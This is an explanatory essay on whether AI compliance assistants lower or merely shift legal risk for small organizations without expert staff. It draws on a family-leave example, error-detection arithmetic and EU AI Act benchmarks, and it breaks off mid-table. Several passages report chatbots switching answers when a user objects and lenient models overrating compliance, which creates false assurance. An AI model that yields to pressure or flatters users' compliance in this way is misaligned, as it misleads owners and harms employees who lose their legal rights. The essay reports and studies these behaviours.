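# Do AI compliance assistants lower risk for organizations without expert staff, or shift it?

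## What compliance assistants do and what lower or shifted risk means

A compliance assistant is software that identifies which legal or regulatory duties apply to an organization and recommends how to meet them. Many recent ones run on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. They appeal especially to under-resourced organizations, meaning businesses, charities and public bodies with no lawyer or compliance specialist on staff and little money to hire one. Whether an assistant makes such an organization safer depends on how often the answers are wrong, whether anyone there can tell, and what the organization would have done without the tool.

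Suppose an employee of a ten-person firm in California asks for eight weeks off to care for a sick parent, and the owner asks a chatbot whether such a small firm has to grant family leave. The chatbot replies that employees qualify under the federal Family and Medical Leave Act only if their employer has at least 50 employees within 75 miles. That is correct (US Department of Labor, 2025). But California has its own family leave law, which covers employers with at least five employees, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Family Care and Medical Leave Fact Sheet*. An employee with more than 12 months' service and at least 1,250 hours of work would probably qualify. If the owner refuses that employee leave because of the chatbot's accurate but incomplete reply, the owner probably breaks state law.

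The answer left out a duty it should have mentioned. The owner has very little basis for deciding whether to act on the answer, since a complete one would have looked just as confident. This invented case is an easy one, and a good chatbot in late 2026 would probably bring up the state law if the owner mentioned California. But owners don't always know which facts matter, and many compliance questions are harder.

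### Kinds of tool

The owner in the example used a general chatbot. Some developers instead confine a chatbot to official guidance or set it up for a single law. *TESSA* (2026), for instance, presents a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT with its developer's own instructions and reference material) that guides small and medium-sized firms through the EU AI Act. But in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) put 110 open-ended questions about the Act to three off-the-shelf assistants and five purpose-built ones, and concluded that specialist development alone does not guarantee better performance.

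Many compliance assistants use no AI. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 free checkers for the Act, and eight were plain questionnaires. Six of the eight branch, choosing each question based on the previous answer, and the other two ask everyone the same questions. A questionnaire gives the same result for the same answers every time, because its author has settled the legal reasoning in advance. Users have to fit their facts into the author's categories, and much of the error arises at this step. In one checker, a user who ticked "real-time biometric identification" was immediately told that the system was prohibited, although the ban concerns law enforcement in public places. None of the 12 checkers tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. The branching questionnaires also mostly stopped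 at sorting a system into a risk category and left out detailed duties such as those on data governance and record-keeping. These tools are still popular, and one run by a non-profit drew an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

Compliance platforms use an organization's own records to help it gather evidence that an auditor or regulator may want. Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025) covers several that deal with privacy law. Older software maps where a company holds sensitive data. Newer products such as DataGrail also identify the most pressing risks and draft a privacy impact assessment, which describes how a product affects people's personal data. A human then approves it. The customers in the article include Robinhood and Patreon, but an under-resourced organization may have nobody qualified to approve the assessment.

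### How a language model arrives at a legal answer

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, including law-firm blogs and forum posts as well as statutes and agency websites, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further to produce answers that people or automated graders rate highly. When the owner types a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many current models first generate long intermediate reasoning in the same way, which helps them answer questions that depend on several conditions.

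This procedure does not require checking the statute. The model works from patterns in what people have written, and much American writing about family leave concerns the federal law, which has a 50-employee threshold. An answer with the wrong threshold reads as fluently as a correct answer. Outright inventions, such as a statute that does not exist, are easy to expose with a search, but near misses, such as a neighbouring provision or the correct rule for a different size of firm, are harder to catch.

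Answers can also vary with the model and with the user's reaction. Tao and colleagues gave the same scenario to one chatbot running on two OpenAI models, both now old. The chatbot wrongly classified the AI system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, and correctly classified it as high-risk, which means lawful under strict conditions, when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, the chatbot first answered "prohibited" and switched to "high-risk" when the user objected. That user was right, but an owner who objects to a correct answer because it is expensive might well get the chatbot to switch too.

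Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search step before the model writes its answer. The developer splits a collection of source documents into passages and indexes them. A search component finds the passages that best match the user's question, and the software places them in the model's input with an instruction to answer from them, usually with citations. Much of the engineering goes into splitting the documents and ranking the passages. *RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026) describes an assistant for multinational pharmaceutical companies that divides long regulatory documents into coherent units and keeps related sections consistent even when they are not adjacent. This matters because a legal rule and its exception can be many pages apart. A second model then takes the question and the candidate passages together as input and ranks the passages by relevance. The developer can update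 the assistant by replacing documents, without retraining the model, and the user gets a reference to check.

A citation can be real, however, and still not support the claim. The chatbot in the example could have cited the federal flyer, which contains the 50-employee condition but does not settle whether an employer in California may refuse leave. Retrieval can also return an outdated version of the right law. The California Department of Fair Employment and Housing's *California Family Rights Act*, a pamphlet from April 2017, gives the threshold for state family leave as 50 employees, and a college website has kept a copy. The threshold fell to five on 1 January 2021, according to the same agency's notice, *Coming Soon* (2020). An assistant that retrieved the pamphlet could quote an official publication word for word and still be wrong. An owner who clicked through would find the quoted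 sentence there and feel reassured. To catch the error, the owner would have to notice the date and suspect that the law had changed.

### What the organization would have done otherwise

Whether the assistant helped the owner depends on what the firm would have done without it. There are three main possibilities.

- The owner does nothing to find out. Someone who has never heard of the state law and would have refused the leave anyway loses little by getting a wrong answer, while a right answer is a clear gain.
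- The owner reads up on the rules alone. This could end at the state's current fact sheet or at the 2017 pamphlet. If the owner would have found the fact sheet and follows the chatbot instead, the result is over-reliance: accepting a wrong AI answer on a question the person would have got right alone.
- The owner pays an expert. A competent employment adviser would ask where the firm is based before answering. The assistant saves the fee, and in exchange the firm gives up a check that would very likely have caught the omission.

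For small firms, paying an expert seems to be the least common of these. *Small business legal needs*, the Legal Services Board's 2021 survey covering England and Wales, found that 32% of small businesses had faced at least one legal issue in the previous 12 months, and only a quarter of those had used professional help. The board's *New research reveals the legal struggles facing small businesses* reports that around half tried to resolve the matter entirely on their own or took no action. Accountants were a more common source of professional help than solicitors.

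Not all of this should be read as harm. The board counted a legal need only where a business would benefit from professional support, according to Legal Futures' *LSB urges Citizens Advice-style service for small businesses*. By that measure, 12% of the businesses with an issue had an unmet need and 3% had a met one, so most of the issues apparently did not amount to a legal need. The survey covers late payment and other trading disputes as well as regulation. But a firm that has never learned of a duty may have no issue to report until somebody complains.

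Just reading the rules takes time. *Playing by the Rules*, Grinkina's 2026 report for the Federation of Small Businesses, a British lobby group, estimates that compliance takes an average of £6,300 and 67 hours a year. These figures are rough because the group's own survey asked people to pick a range. One owner told the group that a form might take five or ten minutes to fill in and two or three hours to understand. More respondents disagreed (40%) than agreed (27%) that regulators' guidance was easy to understand. Among those who found some regulation burdensome, 49% blamed the cost of outside experts, up from 19% in 2017.

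The European Investment Bank's *EIB Investment Survey* (2025) estimates that the time EU firms spend on regulatory requirements costs them 1.1% of turnover, and as much as 1.8% among small and medium-sized companies. The smallest firms may not carry the heaviest load, however. In American research published by the Cato Institute, the average firm spent between 1.3% and 3.3% of its wage bill on compliance, and the share peaked at firms with around 500 employees. Small firms may spend less because many rules exempt them, as the federal leave law does. They may also spend less because they overlook rules that do apply to them. Spending data cannot separate the two explanations, and an assistant would be far more useful if small firms are overlooking rules.

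### Lower risk and shifted risk

A compliance assistant lowers risk when it reduces expected loss, which is the probability of each possible loss multiplied by its size, added up over all possible losses. It shifts risk when it changes who bears a loss, or whether the risk is visible, without a matching fall in expected loss. One tool can do both at once, for instance by lowering the firm's expected loss while raising its employees'.

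Loss can move to another party. A firm that replaces a paid adviser with a chatbot may have nobody to claim against if the advice is wrong, though liability rules vary by contract and country. Tao and colleagues found that checkers often present their output as information only and recommend professional review, which leaves liability with the user. Stacey Brandenburg, a privacy lawyer whom Bloomberg Government interviewed about companies already under regulatory orders, expected those companies, not the vendors of compliance tools, to bear the obligations. The firm can also pass the loss on. If the California owner refuses the leave and the employee never hears of the state law, the error may cost the firm nothing. The employee then bears the whole loss, and anyone counting only the firm's losses would consider the outcome a success.

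Risk can also shift when an assistant replaces a gap the owner knows about with an error the owner doesn't notice. An owner who knows that a question is open might call the state agency, but after a confident reply there seems to be no reason to call. This false assurance, or unfounded confidence that one complies, ends the search for better advice. Small firms that find the rules unclear tend to over-comply, as Grinkina notes. A correct answer saves them that expense, but a wrong one can also remove the safety margin that over-complying gave them.

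The third shift is from now to later. An owner who refuses the leave faces no immediate penalty, but may face a claim if the employee complains. In California the claim may go to mediation first, under a programme described in the California Civil Rights Department's *Dispute Resolution*, which gives employers with five to 19 employees, and their staff, a right to free mediation in family leave disputes before the employee may sue. AI could make such later claims more common, because employees can use it too. In Australia, according to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*, the workplace tribunal's caseload has grown by more than 70% in three years, and since October 2026 anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for it has had to disclose this. The growth surely has several causes, but a firm that relies on employees not knowing their rights is taking a greater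 risk than it used to.

### Access to help and false assurance

The case for compliance assistants starts with the firms that now get no help. These firms would otherwise have to guess, and an assistant gives them an imperfect answer at once, in ordinary language, for almost nothing. Daniel Barber, the head of DataGrail, told Bloomberg Government that companies without resources end up taking on legal risk. Barber sells a remedy for this, but the British survey figures are consistent with his claim. Cheap AI help has also worked in a related field. *UK freelancer recovers unpaid fee with AI in landmark case* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that a British freelancer recovered an unpaid fee in June 2026, in an AI law firm's first debt recovery win. *She skipped the lawyer, used AI, and won her case. Now what?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the freelancer's AI letter cost $2.65 and that the other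 side had a solicitor and a barrister.

The debtor and the court both have reason to challenge a bad debt claim, so the claimant soon learns whether the help was any good. A firm that wrongly believes it complies with the law may hear nothing for years, and the case against compliance tools rests largely on this lack of feedback. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on the current checkers may foster a "false sense of compliance", and advise firms to use them only for a first orientation. Some vendors share the worry. Ben Brook, who runs the privacy platform Transcend, told Bloomberg Government that using no AI is better than using bad AI. The usual safeguard is human review of the output, which Brandenburg considers essential. A large company can assign that work to its privacy staff, but in a ten-person firm the reviewer is the owner who asked the question.

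The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what users would have done without the tool and about the detection rate, the share of wrong answers that users notice and don't act on. A tool that is wrong quite often can still leave users better off if most of them would otherwise have guessed, but it can leave them worse off if many would have found the right page or called the agency and few can spot a wrong answer.

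## The arithmetic of undetected errors

Legal advice is what economists call a credence good, one whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even after using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives examples from two other categories, clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying, and wine, which they can judge once they drink it. Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods to these older categories in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Customers still worry after paying, according to Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, because they may have paid for work that the expert never did or that nobody needed.

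Much of that literature is about dishonest sellers. Fraud matters less here, because a chatbot's developer usually has no stake in whether a ten-person firm grants family leave, but the lack of feedback matters just as much. The California owner who refuses the leave and hears nothing would also have heard nothing after a correct refusal, so the owner learns very little about how often the chatbot is wrong. Paid advisers also sell a credence good, but they may be liable for their mistakes. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes liability as the one institution that reliably keeps such markets working, though real liability rules are imperfectly enforced.

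### When checking is easier than answering

Some answers take far less work to check than to produce. If the chatbot says the threshold for state family leave is five employees and links to the state's fact sheet, the owner can check the number in a minute. Checking whether the rule applies is harder, because the owner may not know whether a regular freelancer counts towards the threshold. Omissions are harder still to catch, because the owner would need a list of the laws that might apply, which is roughly what they asked the chatbot for.

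Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average number of minutes needed to find it. Checking is worthwhile only if the tool's error rate is above κ/(c − R), where c is the loss from a missed error and R is the time needed to repair one, both in minutes. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and the loss from missing it is 600 minutes. The threshold is therefore about 0.85%, so checking is worthwhile for almost any tool.

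Suppose instead that finding an omission takes the owner 100 minutes on average, with the other numbers unchanged. The threshold rises to about 17%, so a tool that is wrong 15% of the time is not worth checking, even though each missed error loses ten hours. Skipping the check can therefore be a reasonable decision. If an employee bears most of the loss, c is smaller for the owner and the threshold rises further.

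In one experiment, programmers were much worse at catching an AI's mistakes when there was no visible sign of trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's mistakes made the supplied checks fail, and participants readily identified these. Other mistakes broke a less obvious requirement while the checks still passed, and participants fixed only 28 of 71. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Participants could see the full list of requirements and run their own tests, neither of which the owner in California can do.

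### Counting the wrong outcomes

Let e be the share of the tool's answers that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the share of right answers that the user wrongly rejects. The share of questions that end badly is then:

wrong outcomes = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The term e(1 − d) represents undetected errors, and (1 − e)f represents right answers that the user rejects. The formula assumes that a user who catches an error then finds the right answer, and that a user who rejects a right answer ends up with a wrong one.

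The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. Out of 100 compliance questions, an unaided owner gets 30 wrong, the assistant 15 and a paid adviser 5.

| Who decides | Calculation | Wrong outcomes per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner alone | | 30 |
| Assistant, owner accepts everything | 15 | 15 |
| Assistant, owner catches 20% of errors | 15 × 0.8 | 12 |
| Same, but owner also rejects 5% of right answers | 12 + 85 × 0.05 | 16.25 |
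| Assistant, owner catches two thirds of errors | 15 × 1/3 | 5 |
| Paid adviser | | 5 |

An owner who catches only one in five of the tool's errors still ends up with 12 wrong outcomes instead of 30. This is the main argument for imperfect help, and it doesn't require the owner to be good at spotting mistakes. But 12 is more than twice the adviser's 5. With f at zero, the owner must catch at least 1 − 5/15, or two thirds, of the tool's errors to do as well as the adviser.

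The result doesn't depend much on what happens after an error is caught. If the owner goes back to guessing on the three questions where the tool's error was caught, and guesses wrong 30% of the time, the total rises from 12 to about 13. Those questions are probably harder than average, so the true figure might be a little higher.

The number of wrong outcomes is much more sensitive to false alarms, because there are far more right answers to reject than wrong ones to catch. If the owner rejects just 5% of the right answers, wrong outcomes rise to 16.25, which is worse than accepting everything the tool produces. At that rate, checking helps only if the owner catches more than 28% of the errors, and the owner would have to catch 95% to match the adviser. Telling people to be more sceptical could therefore easily increase wrong outcomes if they become equally sceptical of right answers.

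Something like this seems to have happened to professional recruiters. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 of them to judge from job applications which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. Recruiters without AI were right 72.3% of the time. Those with an AI that was right about 85% of the time improved on this by only about two percentage points. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that they would have reached 85% by always following the AI. By the formula, they must have rejected at least 12% of its correct recommendations, and more if they caught any of its errors.

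Dell'Acqua concludes instead that people relax when an AI tool is good and can end up worse off. Recruiters with a worse AI, right about 75% of the time, spent roughly ten seconds longer on each application and scored about three points above the unaided group. But the gap between the groups with the better and worse AI was not statistically significant on right-or-wrong accuracy, and was borderline on a measure that also took account of confidence. Collins doubts that the gap would replicate, partly because the two groups also read differently worded descriptions of their tools. The evidence that people relax when a tool is good is stronger than the evidence that they end up worse off.

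### Why detection falls as tools improve

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's cues replace one's own careful search for information (Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*). It leads people to miss problems the machine didn't flag or to follow wrong recommendations. In the original experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid that was right 88% of the time. *Automation*, a report on the research, gives accuracy across all events as about 89% with the aid and 84% without it, so people with the aid did about as well as it would have done alone.

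On the six events where the aid erred, however, people without it were right 97% of the time. Volunteers with the aid were right far less often, according to Aviation Today (2000). The aid reduced total errors but created new ones on events that people handled easily by themselves. The same could happen in the worked example. The 12 remaining wrong outcomes may not all be among the owner's original 30, and some may come from over-reliance on the tool. An employee who loses leave that way is worse off because of the tool, even if the firm makes fewer errors overall.

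Training only partly helps people catch AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Fluent text from a language model may well strengthen the effect, but the review found no study that tests this directly.

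People also miss things more often when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target. When the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Even within a single task, people neglect the rarest targets. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players looking for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

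*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell a target from a distractor did not reliably change. Professionals were about as susceptible to the low-prevalence effect as novices. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on attention.

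These experiments apply only loosely to compliance advice. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and owners who ask legal questions seldom get that feedback. An owner may ask only a dozen such questions a year, too few to develop a habit. But the same owner may use the chatbot all day for emails and invoices, and probably carries that trust over to legal questions. The programming experiment suggests that vigilance can fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between, though these numbers are very small.

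A lower detection rate can still leave fewer undetected errors if there are fewer errors to detect. In the 2005 experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Misses nevertheless fell by over 90%, from 3.5 to 0.3 per 100 images, because targets were so much rarer.

A better compliance assistant can also reduce undetected errors even if its user catches a smaller share of them. Suppose its errors fall from 15 per 100 questions to 5, and the owner, trusting it more, catches only 5% of them instead of 20%. Undetected errors then fall from 12 to 4.75, slightly fewer than the adviser's 5. As long as the owner doesn't reject right answers, wrong outcomes can't exceed the tool's own errors, so once the tool makes fewer than 12 errors per 100 questions, the owner is better off than before even without catching any. Complacency can still outweigh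 a smaller improvement. If the tool's errors fell only from 15 to 14 and the owner stopped catching any, undetected errors would rise from 12 to 14.

In Lijo's model, a user who checks well and knows how often the tool errs lets through the same number of errors per 100 answers however accurate the tool is, until it becomes so accurate that checking is no longer worth the effort. A better tool mostly saves that user time, while someone who can't check at all gets the full reduction in errors. Greater accuracy therefore improves safety most for the people who are worst at noticing mistakes.

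Misplaced trust still lets errors through. Lijo tested this with a language model that checked figures in short business briefs and had explicit instructions about costs. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. This is evidence that the model's logic is consistent, but it doesn't show how business owners behave.

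### What could undo the gain

The calculation so far assumes that users ask the same questions and that every error is equally bad. But users may give a better tool more to do. Suppose an owner who used to ask single questions now has the improved assistant write a staff handbook with ten policies. If each policy has a 4.75% chance of containing an undetected error, and errors are independent, about 39% of such handbooks will contain at least one. An adviser who errs 5% of the time would do no better, so the size of the task alone doesn't make the tool worse than the adviser. The danger is greater if the tool is less accurate on long documents than on short questions, or if having it leads the firm to attempt something it would otherwise have left alone, such as hiring in another state.

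This kind of shift can be sudden. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how carefully to check. A small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can move the worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the worker alone succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A worker who can't check the output and finds the task laborious still does best by delegating, because the effort saved outweighs what the worker loses from the extra failures. The employer has more at stake and ends up worse off. In a small firm, the owner is the one delegating, and employees or customers may have more at stake.

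The assistant may also replace expert advice. If the owner would otherwise have taken a share x of the questions to the adviser and answered the rest alone, there would have been 30 − 25x wrong outcomes. The original assistant, with 12, does worse only if x is above 72%. That seems unlikely for most small firms, since the Legal Services Board found that only a quarter of those with a legal issue used professional help. At that rate, the owner would have had about 24 wrong outcomes without the assistant. But firms presumably save advisers for their most serious problems, so the assistant could reduce errors overall while increasing them on the questions that matter most.

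Giving up the adviser can sometimes make sense. Lijo's break-even cost, which divides what a tool saves by the number of extra errors it lets through, applies to fees as well as time. If the adviser charges £150 a question, the owner saves £15,000 per 100 questions and accepts seven more errors. The saving is worth it if those errors cost less than about £2,100 each on average. A late filing could easily cost less than that, and an unlawful dismissal could easily cost more.

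The tool could lead to fewer but more serious errors. Twelve errors do as much damage as 30 if each does two and a half times as much. That could happen if owners who know they are guessing do more than the rules require, and the tool's confident wrong answers lead them to stop. The improved assistant leaves 4.75 errors, compared with the adviser's 5, so it loses its advantage if its errors are, on average, just over 5% more damaging. Finding out whether AI errors are in fact more serious would take data on their consequences as well as their number.

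Many firms may also make the same mistake at once. Suppose 10,000 firms ask the same question and each has a 12% chance of ending up wrong. If their errors are independent, very close to 1,200 firms will be wrong. If the errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 12% chance that all 10,000 are wrong and an 88% chance that none are. The expected number is the same in both cases, so correlation may not change a single firm's expected loss, but it matters a great deal to a tribunal that has to hear the claims, or to workers who find the same unlawful policy at every employer in town. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalizing the general problem, in which a shared rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off because the failures coincide.

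Using a different brand of chatbot offers limited protection. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On 568 forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Copies of a single model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

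Part of this agreement may reflect hard questions that many models get wrong, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on the baseline the researcher picks. Whatever the cause, when an owner asks a second chatbot to check the first, disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Shared errors are easier to correct, however. A regulator that finds a wrong answer in a widely used assistant can report it once, and the vendor can fix it for every later user, whereas 1,200 owners who each misread the rules differently would need 1,200 corrections.

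## How accurate the tools are when tested without users

The worked example assumed that an assistant gets 15 of every 100 questions wrong. Tests from 2026 suggest that good assistants do somewhat better on a single, well-known law, and that weak ones do much worse. The measured error rate depends heavily on who marks the answers and on whether an incomplete answer counts as wrong.

In early tests, legal AI mostly failed by making things up. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues found that general chatbots often made false claims about American court cases and failed to correct false premises in questions. Vendors of legal research tools promised to fix this with retrieval. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested that promise in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) with about 200 questions. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave a false answer, or cited a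 source that didn't support their answer, between 17% and 33% of the time. Those tests were run in 2024 on products for lawyers, so newer tests are a better guide for a business owner who asks a chatbot about compliance today.

### Scores on the EU AI Act

Virgolin and colleagues wrote their 110 questions about the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026. Some call for a definition. In others, the assistant must identify which parts of the Act matter in a particular case, such as that of a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, adapts a vendor's AI system and puts it into service under its own brand. The regulatory consultancy regenold ran and paid for the test. It approached about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, but only five agreed to enter an assistant, and vendors who expected to do badly had good reason to decline.

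Each question has up to five criteria that a correct answer must meet. One researcher wrote the criteria, another reviewed them, and a language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each answer met each one. Loose correctness is the share of all criteria that the answers met. Strict correctness is the share of questions on which the answer met every criterion. An answer that meets three of four criteria therefore adds three passes to the loose score and nothing to the strict score. The strict score is usually more relevant to an owner, who can break the law by missing a single condition.

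| Assistant | Loose (%) | Strict (%) | Strict after an objection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI (purpose-built) | 95.1 | 90.3 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval | 95.4 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| Pharos Labs (purpose-built) | 95.4 | 89.1 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 94.4 | 89.1 | 84.8 |
| Antifragile AI (purpose-built) | 89.7 | 81.2 | 80.0 |
| Anonymous company (purpose-built) | 88.7 | 80.6 | 85.2 |
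| Search-based model from early 2025 | 83.8 | 70.9 | 76.7 |
| Anonymous university lab (purpose-built) | 71.5 | 62.7 | 61.8 |

Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three off-the-shelf baselines overall. But the overall score combines eight measures, including speed, tone and brevity, and on correctness alone the two winners roughly tie with GPT-5.5. With 110 questions, a strict score near 89% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the order of the top four means very little. The two winners' advantage was in shorter answers and more precise citations, which help a reader who has to check the answer but may not justify an expensive subscription.

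Under the formula for undetected errors, an owner who catches 20% of mistakes would be left with about 8 wrong outcomes per 100 questions using GPT-5.5 with retrieval, compared with 12 in the worked example. With the weakest assistant, the owner would be left with 30, the same number as the unaided owner in that example. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because some failures under strict grading are trivial. On two questions, nearly every assistant failed for answering "not necessarily" where the criterion required a clear no, and Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the question-writer's taste.

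However, an assistant is less likely to get a question fully right when the answer must meet more criteria. The benchmark's 110 questions have about 2.6 criteria each. If an assistant meets each criterion 95.4% of the time and its failures are independent, it should get about 88% of such questions fully right, which is close to the actual scores. A request to list everything a firm must do might have ten criteria, and at the same rate only 62% of the answers would be complete. The benchmark's results fit this pattern. Assistants fully answered a smaller share of the hard questions, but the link with difficulty was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the number of criteria.

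The last column of the table comes from a second round, in which each question followed a long invented conversation about the Act. After the assistant answered, it received an automated reply that the answer seemed wrong and might contain hallucinations, with a request to answer again. Only the second answer counted. The four best assistants lost between 0.3 and 4.3 points, while two weaker ones gained about five. Requesting a second answer may well help a mediocre assistant, but it seems to make a good one slightly less accurate. The automated reply didn't favour any answer, whereas a real owner is more likely to push for a particular one, for instance by insisting that a firm with ten employees must be exempt. The results therefore don't show how well these assistants resist that kind of pressure.

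The top scores are likely out of date, because stronger models have followed GPT-5.5, which came out in the second quarter of 2026. The gap between the best and worst assistants matters more to a buyer than the top scores. All eight assistants were available in the same summer, yet one gave incomplete answers to nearly four times as many questions as another.

### When a lawyer marks the answers

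*TESSA* compares a custom GPT for small firms, also called TESSA, with plain ChatGPT on 100 questions about the AI Act. Both ran on GPT-5. TESSA's developers ran the test and graded each answer as agreeing fully, partly or not at all with an expected answer. In a first pass, with a language model helping to grade, 90 of TESSA's answers and 83 of ChatGPT's agreed fully. A lawyer with more than five years' experience in AI and data protection then reviewed the same answers and found full agreement in 71 of TESSA's and 70 of ChatGPT's.

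Under the lawyer's stricter reading, TESSA's lead shrank from seven points to one, and the number of flawed TESSA answers rose from 10 to 29. Most of these were incomplete rather than false. The lawyer found only two of the 200 answers wrong or misleading, both TESSA's. An owner who catches 20% of the flawed answers would miss 8 in every 100 TESSA answers by the first count and 23 by the second.

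The lawyer also rated other qualities of the answers. TESSA's were "strong" on legal alignment in 53 cases, against 67 for ChatGPT, and "strong" overall in 59, against 75. TESSA scored higher on clarity, 99 to 92, and on how well its answers promoted responsible governance. The added instructions and documents seem to have made the advice easier to follow but somewhat less sound. This is a concern for small firms, because clarity is the quality they can judge for themselves. The test should also have favoured TESSA, because the expected answers drew on guidance that the team had published, and TESSA had the same guidance among its documents.

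A buyer who sees "90% accurate" in a vendor's brochure should therefore ask who or what did the grading. Automated grading scored one assistant 19 points higher than a lawyer did and the other 13 points higher, and such uneven inflation can put products in the wrong order. One lawyer's grading of two assistants is too little evidence to justify subtracting 19 points from every advertised score, but a lead of a few points in automated grading is weak grounds for paying more.

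Automated grading did much better in Virgolin and colleagues' test. A human reviewer checked 50 of GPT-5.4's decisions, about half of them chosen because the model had failed the answer or wavered, and agreed with all 50. This is probably because GPT-5.4 had a narrower job. An expert had already listed what each answer must contain, and the model only had to check whether it was there. The reviewer also checked only whether answers met the criteria, not whether the criteria covered everything important. A model can apply a good checklist reliably, but someone who knows the law has to write it, and the score won't account for any duty the checklist leaves out.

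Lawyers also disagree with each other. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge compliance from a company's paperwork. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 extracts from the technical documents of fictional high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Each extract related to one article of the Act, and the researchers steered about two thirds of them towards a breach. Three members of a six-person team with legal training, which included law students, scored each system from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to comply. Ten models scored the same extracts, and the researchers compared their scores with the median human score.

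The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on all but 7 of the 120 extracts, and GPT-5 did about as well. The weakest, o3 mini, scored the system higher than the experts on 54% of extracts and lower on only 2%. Scoring too high is the dangerous error for a firm checking its own documents, because it gives false assurance. GPT-4o was also lenient, and telling it to be harsh made it less lenient but also less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly stricter than the experts, and GPT-5 was close to neutral. Since o3 mini is a small, cheap model, its result is mainly a warning about products that use cheaper models to save money.

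The experts agreed with each other only moderately, and Marino and colleagues consider the level of agreement too low for strong conclusions. For one extract about credit scoring, two experts chose 5 and the third chose 1. Of the six experts, one was consistently harsh and another consistently generous. The Act was new, with no court rulings to settle such differences, and the results reflect only September 2025. The worked example assumed that a paid adviser makes 5 errors per 100 questions, which may be optimistic for a law on which trained readers can reach opposite conclusions from the same text.

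This test was also easier than what most compliance assistants do, because the models received the relevant article with the document and did not have to identify which rule applied.

### Confident errors

An error does less damage if the assistant signals that it is unsure. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) looked for such signals in chatbots' answers to 60 cases on Indian contract law. They took the facts from known court cases and removed names, dates and places so that a chatbot couldn't recognize the case. In early 2026, they gave these facts to three chatbots through the ordinary consumer interfaces: ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, the free version of Perplexity (which searches the web before answering), and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. Each chatbot had to give a verdict, a legal authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

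| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, of 60 | 53 | 46 | 41 |
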